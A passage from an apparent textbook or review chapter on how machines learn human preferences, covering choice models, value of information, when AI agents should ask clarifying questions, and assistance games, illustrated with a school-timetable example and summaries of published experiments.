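But this depends on β. If β were 1, the same answer would move the beliefs only to 0.24, 0.33 and 0.43. A's expected utility would be about 0.56, and B would still be the best choice. The recommendation changes when β is about 1.8. The district therefore needs some evidence of how consistent the superintendent is, which it could get by asking a few questions twice on different days. The value of β is also meaningful only for a given utility scale. As Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in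 *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, multiplying all the utilities by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant.

The same model can handle other forms of teaching. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each as a choice from a set, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). For a comparison, the set has two members. For a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have done. For an instruction, it contains all the instructions the person could have given, each standing for the courses of action that would satisfy it. If the superintendent picks A from all three timetables, the learner's beliefs move slightly further than before, to 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70, because the superintendent has now chosen A over B as well as C.

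The logistic model assumes that people's mistakes are random. If the superintendent tends to favour whichever timetable comes first on the page, and A always comes first, asking more questions will only make the learner more confident in the wrong weight.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Even a perfectly consistent person's choices may not reveal their exact preferences, because different utility functions can lead to the same behaviour. A superintendent who always picks A from the three timetables could have any weight above 0.6. The exact weight makes no difference until the options change. Suppose a new bus contract allows a fourth timetable, D, with a savings score of 0.8 and a stability score of 0.5. With a weight of 0.65, the superintendent would prefer D, but with a weight of 0.8 they would still prefer A.

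Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave several possibilities open. They propose collecting feedback in several environments, chosen so that each rules out different possibilities. For the district, this would mean asking about imaginary timetables as well as the three real ones.

There is a deeper problem if the learner doesn't know what kinds of mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a set of goals, and a planner that turns those goals into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors. They show that for any behaviour and any goals whatsoever, some planner connects the two. For example, all of these explanations fit a superintendent who chooses A over C:

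- they care mostly about savings and usually pick the better timetable;
- they care mostly about stability and usually pick the worse timetable;
- they care about neither and pick whatever is first on the list.

Changing the situation can rule out some explanations, such as the one about the list. But it can't rule out the exact opposite of the person's goals, paired with a planner that makes exactly the opposite choices, because this pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation. Asking the superintendent what they want doesn't solve the problem either, since their reply is also behaviour to explain.

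Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify their preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, and an explanation in which the person wants to do whatever they do is about as short as any can be. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

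Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Learning preferences is still not hopeless, because people infer each other's goals every day and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. The logistic model includes one too: when β is positive, people choose the better option more often than not. This is reasonable for most decisions, but someone had to choose the assumption, and no amount of data would show that it was wrong.

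### Judging results or judging decisions

A learner can also go wrong by misunderstanding what people are comparing. This matters most when the options unfold over time. Suppose the superintendent compares the first year of two plans. The best possible plan, followed from the start, would eventually earn 10 points.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the first year | 4 | 1 |
| Most points still available afterwards | 2 | 9 |
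| Best possible total | 6 | 10 |
| Shortfall from 10 | 4 | 0 |

Plan X is better if the superintendent judges the plans by *partial return*, the points earned so far, but Y is better if the superintendent judges by *regret*, the shortfall from the best available course. If the superintendent looks ahead and chooses Y, a learner built to assume partial return will wrongly treat that choice as evidence that the superintendent doesn't value the points X earned.

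Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short clips of a fast-moving car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, earning and losing money on the way. They then collected 50 people's comparisons of short clips, 1,812 in all. On average, the partial-return model assigned a probability of about 54 per cent to the answers people chose, and the regret model about 57 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. (These are geometric averages, converted from the prediction errors in the paper.) The regret model did better, but neither predicted individual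 answers well. Both led to nearly optimal driving when data was plentiful, and the regret model succeeded more often with less data.

Unlimited comparisons based on regret would provably always be enough to identify the best behaviour, whereas comparisons based on partial return might not be. Suppose a game deducts one point for each step a van takes until it reaches its goal. A learning algorithm that mistakenly added a point for each step would predict the same partial-return comparisons between clips of equal length, because the error adds the same amount to both. But it would keep the van driving forever.

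Regret also has weaknesses. It depends on people being able to recognise a good decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task, and it ignores luck. People can reasonably disagree about a winning lottery ticket, because someone who judges by results will prefer it to no ticket, while someone who judges by regret will think that buying it was a mistake.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner ends up with a measure of how good each action is compared with the best one available. This measure can still produce good behaviour in the same situation, but it combines what the person wants with what was possible at the time, so it is a poor guide when the options change.

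### Training people to match the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people answered, instead of taking the usual approach of looking for a better choice model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train AI systems, often from comparisons.) They used the same delivery game and taught all participants its rewards, so they knew which answer each model would predict.

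The researchers tried three methods. In the first, the screen displayed the partial return or regret of each clip. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of clips without help. The researchers also repeated this training and tested people on a new game with different rewards. In the third, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each model, first without the method and then with it.

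| Method | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Displaying the quantity worked well, but a real system could not do it because it would already need to know the person's preferences. Training worked for both models in the original game, but only the training on partial return carried over to the new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and those who had learned it did report more difficulty concentrating. Changing the question is much easier, but it helped only with partial return.

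The groups were small, and the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. A closer match also didn't guarantee better learning. After people were trained on partial return, the learner still did poorly, apparently because the van finished early in too few of the clips.

The obvious objection is that this training makes people adapt to the machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is easy to accept in their experiment, because the game's rewards were fixed and everyone knew them. A school timetable has no known correct weights, so it would be hard to tell whether training had clarified the superintendent's preferences or replaced them.

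The participants' own opinions partly support the objection. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those trained on regret averaged 6.3, while those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The second group applied its rule fairly consistently despite often disagreeing with it, so a learning algorithm would receive cleaner data that didn't show the disagreement.

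Some training is harmless and even necessary. The superintendent should know whether a question is about the first year of a plan or its whole life, and explaining this makes the answers clearer without telling the superintendent what to value. But telling the superintendent to ignore later years because the software can't handle them removes something the superintendent may care about. A district can check for this by asking people after training whether they agree with the rule, and by showing them the timetable their answers produce. If they reject either, the district should change the choice model before training them further.

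## Choosing what to ask and when to stop asking

The learner can use a choice model to interpret an answer and, before asking, to predict how each possible answer would change its beliefs and its decision. These predictions let it compare questions and ask only the useful ones, but it needs a measure of usefulness. The two most common measures sometimes rank the same questions in opposite orders.

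### Information gain and value of information

*Expected information gain* is how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about what the person wants. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Three equally likely weights amount to 1.58 bits. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, calculate the gain as follows:

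information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the learner already knew the person's preferences

The subtraction removes unpredictability that has nothing to do with preferences. If the superintendent answered by tossing a coin, the learner could not predict the answer but would learn nothing from it.

*Value of information* is how much an answer should improve the final decision, before subtracting the cost of asking:

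value of information = average expected utility of the best option after the answer − expected utility of the best option now

Suppose again that the three weights are equally likely and that β, the consistency of the superintendent's answers, is 5. Timetable B is the best choice so far, with an expected utility of 0.6. If the next question is "A or C?", the two answers are equally likely. The answer "A" raises the expected utility of timetable A to 0.681, and the answer "C" does the same for timetable C. Either way, the expected utility of the best choice rises from 0.6 to 0.681, so the question is worth 0.081.

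The question "A or B?" is worth much less. The superintendent answers "A" about 41 per cent of the time, which makes A the best choice at 0.650. They answer "B" the other 59 per cent of the time, which suggests that w is low and makes C narrowly the best choice at 0.604. The average is 0.622, so the question is worth 0.022.

| What the learner finds out | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
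|---|---|---|
| Answer to "A or C?" | 0.48 | 0.081 |
| Answer to "A or B?" | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Whether children should keep the same bus driver all year | 1.00 | 0 |
| The exact value of w | 1.58 | 0.133 |

The question about drivers shows that the measures can rank questions differently. If the superintendent is equally likely to say yes or no and always answers reliably, the answer provides one bit, twice as much as "A or C?". But if all three timetables use the same drivers, neither answer can change the decision. A learner that maximised information gain would still ask about drivers first. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give a similar example in which a recruiter can learn one bit by asking either whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea.

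Even a question about w can be worthless. If a learner knows that w is either 0.7 or 0.9, it could gain one bit of information by finding out which, but A is the best timetable in both cases.

Information gain doesn't require a list of options or a utility for each one, and it still makes sense when the same preferences will guide many later decisions. If the district expects to renegotiate its driver contracts next year, the answer about drivers may be useful then.

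### The stopping rule

The learner should keep asking only while the best available question is worth more than the time it takes to answer. To apply this rule, the district has to value the superintendent's time on the same scale as utility. Suppose the time for each question is worth 0.03. "A or C?" is worth 0.081, so the learner asks it, and the superintendent says "A". "A or B?" is now worth nothing, because A would remain the best choice whatever the answer. Asking "A or C?" again on another day would be worth about 0.023, if any mistakes on the two days were independent. Since this is less than 0.03, the learner stops and recommends A.

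The learner stops while there is still a 36 per cent chance that w is not 0.8. Many systems instead ask until their uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold. A learner that had to be 90 per cent sure of w would keep questioning the superintendent even after the likely improvement no longer justified the time.

No series of questions about w can be worth more than knowing w exactly, which is worth 0.133. If even a short meeting with the superintendent would cost more than that, the district should choose B without asking anything.

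In theory, leaving aside the effort of asking, an answer can't make the decision worse on average if the learner updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best option, because the learner can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this. But in a test of leading AI models cited in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), 29 per cent of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a response that suited the user less well than a generic one.

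The stopping rule can also stop too early if the learner considers only one question at a time. If β were 1, a single answer to "A or C?" would leave B as the best choice, so the question would be worth exactly zero. But two answers of "A" would make A the best choice, so asking two such questions would be worth about 0.005 in total. A learner that looked only one question ahead would miss this value, however little effort the questions took.

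A more serious weakness is that the learner can only value answers its model already accounts for. If it had been given only Boston's four main objectives, which left out disruption to families, it would have calculated that asking about disruption was worth nothing, because no answer could have changed its scores. The calculation therefore works well for settling trade-offs between known goals but poorly for finding missing ones.

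De Lima and Yang study conversations with no specified decision, such as oral history interviews. These conversations have no utility from which to calculate a value, so a language model has to judge what is worth pursuing. When 11 models judged the same pieces of information, most pairs of models agreed only weakly or moderately, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. A district that used a language model to interview families could therefore hear about different concerns depending on which model it chose.

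### Asking compared with acting

The timetable example has three possible weights and three options. A request in plain language can have any number of meanings, and the possible responses are just as numerous. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), uses a language model to approximate the calculation. Someone might ask, for example, who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. The method works as follows:

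1. The model lists several hypotheses about what the person means, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores how well each fits the conversation so far and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. It drafts a response and scores it against every hypothesis. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a person would give under each hypothesis, updates its beliefs and drafts a new response. The average score of these new responses, minus the cost of asking and answering, is the value of asking.
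4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise acts. After a real answer, it starts again.

The value of acting also depends on what happens afterwards. If the person can correct a poor response, the machine can learn about their preferences from the correction, much as it would from the answer to a question.

In the timetable example, suppose the learner shows the superintendent a draft of B. Two times in three, the superintendent says B is wrong and the learner switches to the right timetable. If each correction reduces the value by 0.02, showing the draft first is worth 0.733 − 0.013 = 0.720. Asking "A or C?" first would make a correction less likely, but it would raise the value only to 0.726. The question is hardly worth asking, because it now adds about 0.006 instead of 0.081. If the district had to publish the timetable immediately and could not change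 it, the question would add 0.081 again.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on a set of ambiguous questions, using a small language model and simulated users. With one of the more generous limits on message length, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions on average when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.4 questions, received 1.2 corrections, and gave slightly better answers. With the tightest limit, allowing corrections slightly raised the total number of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2. A method that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold did not adapt this way. It needed 3.9 questions when its answer was final, and 11.9 questions and corrections when users could correct it.

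The same experiment tested a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain instead of value of information. With the most generous limit and final answers, this version asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536 out of 1 for correctness, while the standard version asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The extra questions therefore reduced uncertainty without improving the answers.

### Results on household tasks

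Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on planning household cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who may want non-dairy milk or their drink served first. The table shows the percentage of a simulated person's preferences that each method satisfied. "New people" are those whose preferences were not in the examples or training data.

| Method | Questions per task | Familiar people | New people |
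|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | about 2 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | nearly 10 | 44.1 | 42.9 |
| Always asks | about 22 | 52.1 | 50.8 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | about 2 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | about 2 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 0 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

With example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with about 44 per cent for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The figure for new people is fairer, because the examples for familiar people included the person's own profile.

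The stopping rule does not explain all of this improvement, because how the system represents its beliefs seems to matter at least as much. The best version of REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the person wants non-dairy milk. Without examples, a version that instead compared six complete profiles satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of preferences, no better than the ordinary agent.

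Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason did not lead it to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. At levels above "low", it rarely asked for clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra effort to compose a better answer without checking whether they had understood the question.

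A machine can sometimes answer every likely meaning of a question instead of asking or guessing which one the person intends. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, often did this, for example by naming the actors in four versions of the film. When the model used some reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask questions. However, the scoring did not penalise length, and the approach only works when the person can pick out the relevant part. It would not work for a district's timetable, because the district can run only one.

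Nine human annotators agreed with the simulated users on 72 of 89 decisions about whether an answer was satisfactory, but with only 8 of the simulated users' 18 rejections. Some of the answers the annotators accepted looked fine but contradicted what the user was supposed to have meant. This is a problem for any system that acts first and relies on corrections, because people may not notice that a correction is needed.

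### Questions for a new person

The timetable learner began with equal probabilities for the three weights. Data on what other superintendents wanted could have given it better starting probabilities. Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), first learns from many people's complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. For each new person, it asks the question with the highest information gain about their whole profile, updates its estimates, and predicts the preferences it never asked about.

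The test used medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. Simulated users cared about how the system explained its answer, such as whether the explanation was formal or funny. Each problem had 15 possible preferences, but a user typically cared about only two to four. The table gives average scores across the four kinds of problem, where a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's full profile scores 100.

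| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Assume the user is average | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

Most of CAPE's score came from information about what people usually want, and its five questions added only about five points. The language model did worse than a method that asked nothing, and on the mathematical problems it asked everyone the same questions, whatever they answered. When two users gave different answers, CAPE asked them different next questions in 39 to 62 per cent of cases, but choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question per user.

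A learner that relies on typical preferences may misjudge people with unusual ones. For example, a superintendent who wants savings but also, unusually, short bus rides might get a timetable with long rides because the learner never asked about ride length. Bose and colleagues warn that the learned patterns may contain social biases, and recommend that people be able to correct what a system has inferred about them.

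Li and colleagues trained a language model to copy a program that always asks the question with the highest information gain. In one task, the model asked a simulated viewer to compare ten pairs of films, then recommended one of 40 others. On a scale where 0 is the viewer's favourite and 1 their least favourite, the model's average recommendation improved from 0.50, about the same as picking at random, to 0.10. The program it copied scored 0.07. But the skill did not transfer to a type of task missing from the training, so a model trained on films might not ask good questions about timetables.

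People may not answer a survey question, especially a long one, but all of these methods assume that they will. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) therefore multiply a question's information gain by the probability that a person will respond. Suppose a choice among ten timetables provides 1.2 bits but only 30 per cent of families would answer, while a choice between two provides 0.5 bits and 80 per cent would answer. The shorter question is better, with an expected 0.40 bits per family against 0.36.

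Fukuda and Inoue tested the idea only in numerical simulations. Their method leaves its estimates unchanged when someone does not respond, which is reasonable if people skip questions at random. In a survey like Boston's, where families at schools with more disadvantaged pupils responded less often, the method would give those families too little weight.

### When to ask during a long task

An AI agent that works through dozens of steps also has to decide when to ask. If it asks at once, it may interrupt someone about a detail it would soon have found itself, but if it waits, it may have to redo work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the value of an answer falls at least in proportion to the share of the work that already depends on the missing detail. If 60 per cent of the steps so far rest on a guess about the goal, an answer can be worth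 at most 40 per cent of what it was worth at the start.

To measure this, they removed a detail from the instructions for a task, then supplied it after the agent had completed a set share of the expected steps. The agents could not ask for it. The experiment used four AI models, 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A "goal" detail is about what the agent should produce, and an "input" detail is about which data it should use.

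| When the agent got the detail | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% of the steps | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

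In the tool-use tasks, telling the agent a detail about the goal helped almost as much after 10 per cent of the steps as at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 per cent. Details about inputs helped less at the start and still helped a little until about halfway. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should check the goal within its first few actions and ask about inputs in the first half of the task.

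The first part of this advice is sensible, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. In code repair, learning the goal after 90 per cent of the steps still raised the success rate from 46 to 71 per cent. In a third set of tasks, based on office work, success was so rare that timing had no clear effect. Gulati and colleagues also state that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the table supports this clearly only for input details that arrived very late in the tool-use tasks. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

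In a further 300 sessions on the office tasks, the agents could question a simulated user at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the standard of the tool-use tasks, the two models that asked usually did so too late for questions about the goal. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

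### Several tasks and one person

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person has to do. A manager may supervise several agents, and answering one keeps the others waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may be in existing records. It can search the records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the information. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

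An agent with nothing else to do should continue searching while it waits for an answer if

chance that the search succeeds × (cost of an answer + expected cost of waiting) > cost of the search.

Suppose an answer from the manager reduces the payoff by 1, each period of waiting by 1 and each search by 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The expected wait is two periods, so another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3 per cent. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain the information, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it when it is there, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

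It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do. It can ask immediately and carry on working, whereas searching the records would interrupt that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits for the manager, so it may as well search the records first. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

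The manager has to consider all the tasks together when deciding which question to answer first. In one example, the manager is always available. One task is urgent, but its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer in the records. Another is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10 per cent chance. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer the urgent one first, by a small margin (an expected total cost of 6.10 against 6.14). Adding a third task that only the manager can resolve makes it better to answer the less urgent question first (7.36 against 7.65), because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for the third.

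Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues developed an approximation. It calculates exactly how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, then adds up these delays to estimate the cost of a plan. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average cost was 0.07 per cent above the best possible. It was 18 to 31 per cent lower than with three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. The method also reduced the cost by 2.3 per cent with four tasks and 12.1 per cent with 48, compared with a policy that ignored how the tasks delay each other.

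They also tried the method with AI agents that made purchasing decisions and a scripted manager who always gave the right answer. When searches were expensive and the manager was rarely available, the method saved an average of 11 per cent over the policy that ignored delays, though the savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, it saved nothing, because asking every question worked just as well. The model doesn't let agents act on a guess and correct it later, which is often the cheapest choice in REVOIR.

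### How people decide whether to ask

The tests of REVOIR, CAPE, film recommendation, long tasks and shared attention used simulated users, who have fixed preferences and never get tired. For a real person, the fortieth question is probably more of a burden than the first, so a learner that assigns the same burden to every question may ask too many.

There is some evidence from real people in the machine's position, deciding whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) predicted that people ask when they stand to lose a lot by acting without full information. This expected loss equals the value of knowing everything, which is 0.133 in the timetable example.

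In their first experiment, 125 people chose how to respond in situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the list was long, people were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure. When the list was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they more often just named every drink.

In the second experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Making the instruction ambiguous raised the rating by about 20 points, but making it more ambiguous had no further effect. The rating was only 4 or 5 points higher when the possible mistake was serious. People therefore responded to both uncertainty and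 the seriousness of a possible mistake, as the theory predicts, but seriousness affected them much less than whether a mistake was possible. The situations were imagined, and people might be more careful in real ones.

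## Teaching a machine that knows it is being taught

A machine can learn what people want by observing their actions as well as by asking questions. People who know that a machine is watching can choose actions that make their wishes clearer. An assistance game models both the person's teaching and the machine's learning.

### What an assistance game contains

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by its parts:

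- the states, which are the situations the person and the machine could be in;
- the actions open to each of them;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- the possible goals, with starting probabilities that both players know;
- the reward for each combination of state, actions and goal;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

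At the start, chance picks a goal, θ, and only the person sees it. At each step the person and the machine act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Both try to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, h₀, m₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, m₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, h₂, m₂; θ) + …

where R is the reward, s is the state, h and m are the actions of the human and the machine, and γ is the discount factor. For the school district, θ could be the trade-off weight w, the state could be a draft timetable, and the actions could be changes to the draft.

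The machine doesn't need to store everything that has happened, because at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about the goal.

The shared reward in an assistance game rules out some kinds of help. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes training an AI coach for drone racing. A student pilot wants to fly well now and may be content to rely on the coach, but the coach's reward depends on how well the student would fly alone, so this is not an assistance game. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes with the coach cut lap times by 27.9 per cent on average, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent for two other AI coaches. An assistant that shares a superintendent's goal of finishing this year's timetable has no reason to make them better at planning next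 year's, unless the goal includes that too.

### Why the less productive action can be better

In the paperclips-and-staples example, the person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, and the robot assumes that people make whatever is worth most to them.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
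|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is more productive, but it leads the robot to overestimate how much the person prefers staples. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 and gains about 4. Making one of each is better whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if a paperclip were worth exactly 0.5.

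People do make sacrifices like this. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) reports two experiments with about 60 people each. In the first, everyone knew which of three places on a grid held a reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the places, one route revealed the destination more clearly than another. People who were showing a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 of three rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

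In the second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or took away points. People who were showing someone else which colours were safe took detours across those colours and retraced their steps. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. A standard learning algorithm inferred the rewards better from the demonstrators' paths, even though it modelled everyone as just doing the task. However, the demonstrators thought they were teaching another person, and they might teach a machine differently.

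### Literal and pragmatic learners

That algorithm is a *literal learner*, which treats each action as simply an attempt at the task. A *pragmatic learner* also accounts for the possibility that the person chose the action as a signal.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a person wants to make soup but the robot starts out believing they want salad. The person does nothing for one turn. A literal learner fails to work out the recipe, but a pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew the robot was unsure, would have added spinach.

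In simulations with four recipes, the pragmatic robot and a teaching person made the right meal 97 per cent of the time when the person was fairly consistent (a β of 5). A literal robot and a person who ignored what it was learning did so 46 per cent of the time. When the person was very erratic (a β of 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so pragmatic reading helped little. The simulated people behaved exactly as their robot assumed, but real people may not.

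### The block-building example

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses a smaller example to show where a literal learner gets stuck. A person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, while the other shape, which is lower, needs both at the side. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

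Suppose the person wants the lower shape, and the robot's starting belief in that goal is b. The person's clearest action is to put a block at the side. A literal learner reasons that someone who wanted the lower shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the L could place either block first and so would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, its new belief in the lower shape is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

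If b is 0.2, the robot's new belief is one third, which still makes the L twice as likely as the other shape, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the L. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the L and completes it with a block at the side. Either way, the person gets the wrong shape whenever b is below one third. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

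Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the person cannot steer it to the right goal. The off-switch game concerns a different problem, where the person cannot switch the robot off.

A pragmatic learner starts from the same belief but reasons further:

1. It imagines a person who builds as if alone.
2. It imagines a literal robot that interprets that person's actions and usually, but not always, makes the best response.
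3. It imagines a teacher who chooses each action with the literal robot's response in mind.
4. It assumes that the real person is this teacher.

The table shows how many points the imagined teacher can expect when b is 0.2 and the literal robot's own β is 1. This robot puts the last block at the side 34 per cent of the time after a block at the side, and 88 per cent of the time after a block on top.

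| The teacher wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The lower shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A teacher who wants the L does better to put a block on top, because this leaves the literal robot less uncertain. A perfectly consistent teacher therefore puts a block at the side only when they want the lower shape. When the pragmatic learner sees a block placed at the side, its belief in the lower shape rises from 0.2 to 1, and it completes the correct shape.

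A less consistent teacher gives a weaker signal. If the teacher's β is 5, the belief rises to about 0.71, which is still enough for the robot to choose correctly. If β is 1, the belief rises only to 0.31 and the robot builds the L. The signal also depends on the imagined literal robot sometimes making mistakes. If it never did, it would complete the L after either action, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer one action to the other.

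### When one signal is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning produces the best possible pair of strategies for the whole game if two conditions hold. Each goal must have an action that a teacher would not use for any other goal, and signalling the goal must leave the pair able to earn as much as if the robot had known it from the start. The calculation is then fast, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

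The block example meets both conditions, but many tasks don't. In the paperclip example, the signal lowers the payoff by 0.02. When the learner asks a superintendent "A or C?", the two possible answers can't distinguish among three possible weights.

The person and the machine also have to agree on what the signals mean. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The pair would do equally well if both understood the blue button to mean the red object and the red button to mean the blue one. In the block example, both players can rely on the literal meaning of each action, because both can work out what someone building alone would do. This helps less when an action has no obvious literal meaning.

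### If people are not teaching

A pragmatic learner can draw the wrong conclusion if the person is just doing the task and not trying to teach. The table shows how often each robot builds the right shape when one person in five wants the lower shape, matching the robot's prior, and everyone is perfectly consistent.

| | The person teaches | The person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
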